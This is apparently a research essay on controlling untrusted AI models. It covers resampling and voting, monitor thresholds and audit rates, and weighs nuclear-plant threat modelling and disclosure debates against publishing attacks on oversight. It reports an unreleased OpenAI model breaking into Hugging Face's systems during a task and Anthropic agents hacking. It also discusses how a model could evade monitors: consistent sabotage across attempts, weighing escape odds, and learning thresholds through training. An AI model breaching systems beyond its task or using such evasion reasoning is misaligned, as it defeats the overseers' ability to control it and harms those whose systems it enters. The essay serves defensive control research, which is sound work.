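An operator who can recognise a good attempt will find one among three 97.3% of the time. An operator who can only take a majority vote does much worse, because at least two of the three attempts will be bad 21.6% of the time. If the model misbehaves on more than half of its attempts, voting is worse than relying on a single attempt. At a 70% misbehaviour rate, the majority would be bad 78.4% of the time.

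If the fault lies in the input, such as a misleading file the model reads on every attempt, all three attempts fail together, so the chance of three bad attempts is the same as the chance of one, 30%. Errors can also be correlated for other reasons, as they are between different models.

Most cases probably lie somewhere between. Suppose 20% of tasks have an input that makes every attempt bad, and on the rest each attempt is bad with probability 0.125. A single attempt is still bad 30% of the time, but three attempts are all bad

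0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

of the time, more than seven times as often as under independence. An operator who had measured only single attempts couldn't tell the two situations apart. Repeating a sample of known test tasks would reveal the difference, since two attempts would both be bad 21% of the time instead of 9%.

Three bad attempts by the untrusted model are a good reason to hand the task to a trusted one. But the trusted model may also fail if it reads the same misleading file, so the operator should check the input before the handover.

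Voting worked for Sarmenta because most volunteers were honest. When an operator resamples one untrusted model, every vote comes from that same model. If it deliberately does the same harmful thing each time, its attempts will agree, just as the votes of colluding volunteers would. Operators therefore can't treat agreement between its attempts as evidence of safety.

### Setting a threshold without a safe region

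Simplex depends on knowing which states are safe. Engineers can measure an aircraft's speed and angle, then use physics to predict what the simple controller could do next. Some software tasks, such as sorting, are even easier to check. But most code has no equivalent of the recovery region, because nobody can list every harmful state of a large program. Research is even harder to check, because a misleading conclusion may look exactly like a sound one until someone repeats the work.

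Without a safe region, the operator has to decide from the estimated probability of harm. Handing a task to the company's trusted model costs 0.2 good results on average, since the trusted model does well 70% of the time instead of 90%. If a harmful change would do as much damage as losing *H* good results, the operator should hand the task over when

P(harm) × *H* > 0.2.

The table applies this rule to the monitor from the company example, whose scores average two standard deviations higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. One task in 1,000 is harmful, and the trusted model's version is always harmless.

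| Damage from one harmful task (*H*) | Share of tasks handed over | Share of harmful tasks caught | Good results lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 9% | 74% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 96% | 85 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 99.8% | 166 |

The audit budget doesn't limit these numbers, because the trusted model does the extra work. With *H* = 100, handing over 9% of tasks catches 74% of the harm, while the engineers' 20 audits catch 47%.

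However, the calculation needs a probability, and the monitor gives only a score. Operators can estimate the probability from past cases if the harm is accidental and fairly common. They have few past cases of deliberate sabotage, and a model that adapts to the monitor would make estimates from even those unreliable. *H* is easier to adjust. A correction to a help page might justify an *H* of 10, while a change that lets a program send customer data outside the company might justify 10,000, high enough to send most such changes to the trusted model even when they look harmless.

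## Do written attacks change practice, and what do they leave out?

An operator who sets *H* at 10,000 for changes that could leak customer data is putting a number on a particular harm, which somebody had to describe first. But companies often know about a danger for years before they spend money to prevent it, so a description may change little until something goes wrong.

### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

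In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It first stopped its most advanced models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. It also made three longer-lasting changes:

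- It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
- It required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also separated riskier jobs from the internet, so that one break-in would not open the way to other networks.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Until then it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and some training runs with tools had no such monitoring.

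In the new monitoring system, detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Suspicious activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system flags it. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

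OpenAI made these changes partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company says it was not simply reacting to the breach. A company might prefer that explanation, but at least one change supports it. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the threshold, OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and testing.

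OpenAI had first published the framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A written threshold therefore changed practice, but only when a measurement suggested that a model had reached it. The incident itself prompted the immediate halt to jobs that could run code. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after incidents involving its own models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

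In the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that many recent AI incidents had been "preventable with existing methods", and called for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers would adopt them. Their judgement is about AI incidents in general, not the Hugging Face case specifically, but OpenAI's response to that case is consistent with it. Isolating untrusted code and restricting its network access were standard security measures long before 2026, and the incident made OpenAI more willing to accept the cost and delay of using them.

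Written attacks have sometimes changed practice without an incident. IBM's team strengthened DES against an attack that nobody outside the team had published, whereas many software developers left Kocher's published defence switched off until somebody demonstrated a practical attack. One likely reason is that IBM could choose its tables before anyone had built the chips, but the software developers would have had to slow down working servers.

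### A written attacker for nuclear plants

The fullest example of a defence built around a written description of an attacker comes from US nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to be able to defeat the attackers described in a "design basis threat". According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, this description has been part of the agency's regulations since 1979. One version covers sabotage that could release radiation, and another covers the theft of nuclear material.

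The July 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes attackers who are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group, several groups or separate individuals. They have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles, and help from an insider who may disable alarms or only provide information. Plants must also prepare for an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle or boat, and a cyber attack.

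The public text leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons, which the NRC keeps secret. Each plant designs its own defence, and mock attacks test whether it works. These take place at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. A mock force from outside the plant tries to enter the vital area and simulate damage to a "target set" of important safety components.

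In the rule that revised the written threat, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) explained that the mock attackers can study a plant's defences and decide whether to split up or concentrate their force. A plant therefore can't pass by preparing for one route. But the exercise still tests only attackers with the abilities described in the written threat.

### How the threat changed after September 2001

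In April 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to be able to defend against a tougher threat. Congress then gave the NRC 12 factors to consider, including the events of 11 September 2001, and the NRC wrote the main changes into its regulations in 2007.

| Earlier text | 2007 text |
|---|---|
| "Several persons" or a "small group" | One or more groups, individuals, or both, through one or more entry points |
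| Four-wheel-drive vehicles | Land vehicles of any kind, and boats |
| A bomb in a four-wheel-drive land vehicle | A bomb in any land vehicle or a boat, possibly coordinated with an assault |
| Inside help from an individual | Inside help from an unspecified number of people |
| No explicit cyber attack | A cyber attack |

Some of these changes came from argument as well as experience. One member of the public asked the NRC to assess cyber attacks thoroughly and include them in the design basis threat, and the NRC agreed to name them explicitly. The 2001 attacks led the NRC to add the words "kill or be killed", though it said it had assumed this level of commitment since its first design basis threat.

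The NRC considers tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, so it can consider a plan that exists only in writing if it comes from someone who might carry it out. To decide how many attackers to assume, the NRC analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks and looked at attacks on protected sites and at training manuals.

Even a well-documented attack didn't settle how many attackers nuclear plants should prepare for. Some commenters wanted 19, the number who took part on 11 September. The NRC replied that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings. The FBI had counted one act by four coordinated teams. The same event could therefore justify preparing for 19 attackers or for about five.

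Operators of AI models have no comparable record of hundreds of deliberate attacks by models and no training manuals to study, so they must rely mainly on tests and on what researchers can imagine. The NRC's approach would still help them separate behaviour that people have observed from behaviour that they have only proposed.

### What the written attacker leaves out

Most public comments on the proposed rule concerned attacks from the air, which the NRC left out of the threat. It reasoned that stopping an aircraft would require military weapons, which private guards could not reasonably be expected to have. Guards would also need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and firing might harm people nearby.

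The NRC did require plants to prepare for the damage. In February 2002 it told them to plan for a wide range of threats, including an aircraft impact. In 2006 it ordered further measures to limit the consequences of losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release radioactivity that could affect public health.

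Aircraft attacks helped prompt these measures, but many would work whatever caused the fire. Similarly, a restore procedure for software helps after sabotage even if nobody anticipated the saboteur's method.

An older omission is in a separate regulation, which doesn't require nuclear plants to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service (2008) connects this rule with the fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. In that case, describing an attack led the government to exempt plants from having to defend against it.

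Critics also questioned how the NRC chose the threats it did include. GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the number of attackers the NRC chose generally matched what its own threat specialists had recommended, but some other important elements didn't. NRC staff had changed some of their recommendations after hearing from the industry, which objected to certain weapons, among other things. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO found that the process made it appear that the NRC had considered what the industry found feasible to defend against instead of what terrorists might do.

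In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian told Congress that the industry could lobby NRC staff to lower the standards. POGO, a watchdog group, had been campaigning on the issue for years. GAO's more cautious finding concerns the appearance of influence and doesn't establish that the industry determined the result.

The NRC's definition of the threat takes feasibility into account. The NRC describes the threat as the set of features against which private guards "should reasonably have to defend", and says it isn't meant to be a worst case because people can always think of another attack. This divides responsibility sensibly, but it can mislead anyone who reads the threat as an estimate of what attackers can do.

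An AI company could make the same mistake. If its engineers can audit 20 tasks a day, they may be tempted to describe an attack that 20 audits would catch. It would be safer to write one document estimating which attacks the model could carry out and another listing the ones the company has decided to defend against. Comparing the two would show how much risk the company is accepting.

### Designing from principles instead

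Another approach is to start with rules that limit misuse of any kind. The best-known rules for computers come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for students the pages that explain their reasoning. Testers had found ways into many different general-purpose systems, and nobody had a complete method for building one without flaws. Designers were trying to prevent every unauthorised action, which is harder than making a system do one particular thing. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal their mistakes, because most users never try to open files they aren't supposed to see.

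Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight principles drawn from experience. They were writing about computers that many people shared, and the right-hand column below applies their principles to AI control.

| Principle | Meaning | A control feature that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access their work requires | A model that edits help pages can't open customer records |
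| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Permission to start a task doesn't cover every later action |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it | If the monitor stops working, changes wait |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys | The model can't release its own work |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery as possible | The model and its monitor run on separate computers |
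| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | An ordinary program keeps running totals of suspicion |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | The audits still work if the model knows the rules but not which tasks people will check |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to understand and use | Engineers can tell what an alert means and how to respond |

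An operator could justify all of these features without imagining an attack by the model. Saltzer and Schroeder defended least privilege partly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to examine if a question arises about misuse. Both reasons would apply to an honest model that sometimes deletes the wrong file.

The principles drew on experience that included break-ins, so although they don't depend on any one attack, they partly summarise what many earlier attacks had in common.

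Smith (2012) found that five of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles were still widely used: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. The other three, including simplicity and ease of use, had largely fallen out of use. Software companies make money by adding features, which works against simplicity, and people put up with passwords even though they don't find them easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted whether two further ideas, measuring an attacker's effort and recording break-ins, suited computers, but most security specialists now accept both.

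Smith calls complete mediation sensible but obsolete. On a modern network, firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each make part of the decision, and no single device has enough information to catch everything. The rule also does little against harm spread over many steps, because each step may pass its permission check and the rule doesn't require the operator to check their combined effect.

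Many of OpenAI's changes in August 2026 fit the principles on the 1975 list. The company reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and told staff to pause suspicious activity unless they could show it was harmless, which is a fail-safe default. But these principles had been available for half a century, so publishing a list of good principles doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply them, and neither does publishing a list of attacks.

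### Why principles need numbers and lists need testing

Principles can tell an operator to check a model's work, but they rarely say how much of it to check. The operator needs some idea of the attack to choose a number. Suppose engineers pick tasks at random, always recognise a harmful one, and want a 95% chance of catching at least one before the attack is complete. If the attack requires *n* harmful tasks, the share *q* that they must audit satisfies

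1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.95.

For the company with 1,000 tasks a day, this gives the following results.

| Harmful tasks the attack requires | Share of tasks to audit | Audits per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 150 | 2% | 20 |

The company's 20 audits are enough against an attack that takes 150 steps, but an attack that takes ten steps would require about 13 times as many audits. The company could not work this out from principles such as least privilege or simplicity. A nuclear plant has the same problem when it decides how many guards to employ, which is why the secret numbers in the design basis threat matter.

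Choosing the number of audits based on one attack can give false confidence about others. If the company expected 30 harmful tasks and paid for 95 audits a day, it would catch an attack with ten harmful tasks only 63% of the time, and an attack with one less than 10% of the time.

The wording of a list can narrow a defence in the same way. Before 2007, the NRC's provision for vehicle bombs referred to four-wheel-drive land vehicles, so a plant could satisfy it without considering an ordinary car or a boat. DES had a more technical version of this problem. Its tables resisted the attack its designers knew about but were poorly arranged against linear cryptanalysis.

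The two approaches can correct some of each other's mistakes. Least privilege would limit the harm from a single act that the company's random audits would probably miss, while a written attack can show that the company has set its audit rate too low. The Singapore Consensus combines them to some extent. The ten principles in its companion report on AI agents begin with least privilege and include "adversarial resilience", which a developer can't test without choosing some attacks to try.

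### Would a capable model find the strategy anyway?

If written attacks help operators to choose their defences, publishing them would help more operators. It might also help an untrusted model. A common argument for publishing has four steps:

1. A model capable of carrying out a strategy is capable of thinking of it.
2. Publishing the strategy therefore gives the model nothing new.
3. Some defenders haven't thought of the strategy and would benefit from reading about it.
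4. Publishing therefore helps defenders more than it helps the model.

Ordinary crime offers some support for the first two steps. When Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key for certain locks with little more than a metal file, angry locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, locksmiths and criminals had known the method for decades, so building owners presumably had the most to learn from it.

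The law professor Peter Swire compared this kind of argument to the theory that stock prices already reflect all existing information. If attackers already know everything relevant, disclosure can't help them. Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that attackers need to know only enough to succeed, and that outsiders can't easily tell how well information circulates among criminals. Swire replied that there is less reason to keep a weakness secret if partial information is enough, especially for attackers who can keep trying until something works.

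A mathematical argument supports a weaker conclusion, that openness helps both sides equally. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* starts from the finding that, after *t* hours of testing and repair, a large program fails at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. If *K* is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

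If hiding the program's code makes every flaw five times harder to find, the defenders' 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours would have with the code available. An attacker with the code would therefore find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, but an attacker without it would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours. Secrecy slows both sides by the same factor, so the effects cancel out.

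The result depends on there being many independent flaws, which people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson presents it as a way to identify the differences that matter in practice, as a frictionless model does in physics. A control protocol, by contrast, may have only a few serious weaknesses, a single weakness may affect every copy, and operators may take months to fix it.

### Cost, speed and reliability

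The weakest part of the argument for publishing is the inference that a model gains little from a published strategy if it could have found the strategy itself. Publication might still let the model find it sooner, with less effort or with more confidence.

Secrecy makes an attacker work harder, and Gene Spafford of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argued that this extra work does provide some security. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged a similar view among people used to military security, who thought that a secret design could increase the risk of detection. For an untrusted model, that risk may matter more than the extra work. A model might think of 20 strategies in seconds, but if it has to try them to find the one that works, each attempt gives the operators a chance to notice.

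The best evidence on speed comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws disclosed fully to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed more narrowly. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The attackers were human, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI.

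Defenders can be slow to act on what they learn, which limits the benefit of publishing attacks. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. When Anderson was writing, most attacks on networks used published flaws for which a fix existed but had not been installed.

Reliability matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt. If a model would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping, it would benefit on average only if its chance of escaping was above 90%. If it thought of a strategy and estimated a 70% chance of escaping, it would do better not to try. A published experiment in which the strategy escaped detection 95% of the time could change that decision, even though the model already had the idea.

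This suggests that a description of an attack is less dangerous than its measured success rate against a particular protocol. But defenders also need success rates to decide which weakness to fix first. Developers could share those figures privately and publish only the general weakness and a remedy.

Publishing the first attack on a system can also attract more work on the same target. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, whose obscure design had received little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Because the design had gone so long without scrutiny, the banks had missed two decades of chances to repair it.

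A paper written to warn operators about an attack could end up in a future language model's training data. The Singapore Consensus includes research on shared filters that would keep weapons-related material out of training data, and developers could try to filter out descriptions of attacks on oversight too. But a model with internet access could still read the paper, and a capable model might work out the attack from related material.

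### When disclosure helps the defender

Swire's 2004 model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, treats the effects on attackers and defenders as separate questions. The answers give four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
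| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A general warning to combine suspicion scores across copies of a model belongs in the open-source case, because many operators could use it and a capable model would probably expect it already. The list of tasks that engineers will audit tomorrow belongs in the military case, because it would greatly help a model but not outside defenders. A newly tested attack that gets past several companies' monitors belongs in the information-sharing case, because both models and defenders would learn something valuable from it. The public-domain case covers facts that everyone already knows, such as the existence of random audits.

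*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains the effect on attackers with the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it next time. The owner can dig several pits or keep moving them, so that each visit is like the first. A hidden camera works for longer because trespassers may never discover it.

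In a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire wrote that computers differ from physical sites in large part because they face many attacks, and attackers learn from each one and share what they learn. Firewalls and popular programs are easy to probe repeatedly, so their owners can't rely on secrecy for long.

A control protocol can be more like a site facing its first attack if operators hide their audits and give each copy of the model a fresh start. Keeping the choice of audits and the alarm threshold secret then helps more than it would for a firewall. But this advantage disappears if the company trains the model on the monitor's ratings, because training gives the model a vast number of attempts with feedback after each. This probes the monitor very effectively, even if the model never deliberately tests it.

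Operators may also underestimate how much an AI model learns. Shostack criticizes Swire's model on this point, arguing that a defender who underestimates an attacker's learning will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. An operator should therefore test whether the protocol still works when the AI model knows its rules, because a protocol that fails this test depends on a secret that may not last.

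How disclosure affects defenders depends on who needs the information. Swire's model favours secrecy when an organisation can identify its own defenders and order them to adopt a repair, as an army can. It favours disclosure when many outsiders use a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them act. A few leading AI developers could warn each other privately about a new attack strategy. The many more companies that run AI agents, including those using open-weight models, would probably have to learn about it from published work.

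Telling the leading developers about an attack before publishing it would give them time to prepare a fix. But the delay needs a limit, or other designers will stay exposed, as they did during IBM's long silence about DES. Spafford, who defends some uses of secrecy, objects when owners try to suppress a known flaw indefinitely.

The NRC's design basis threat sets out the attacks that nuclear plants must resist. The NRC publishes the kinds of attack but keeps the numbers secret, so members of the public were able to point out that cyber attacks were missing, but they can't judge whether the numbers are high enough. An AI company could likewise publish the kinds of misbehaviour its protocol covers and keep its thresholds secret. It would then need an independent auditor with access to both, as GAO had when it compared the NRC's final choices with the recommendations of the NRC's specialists.
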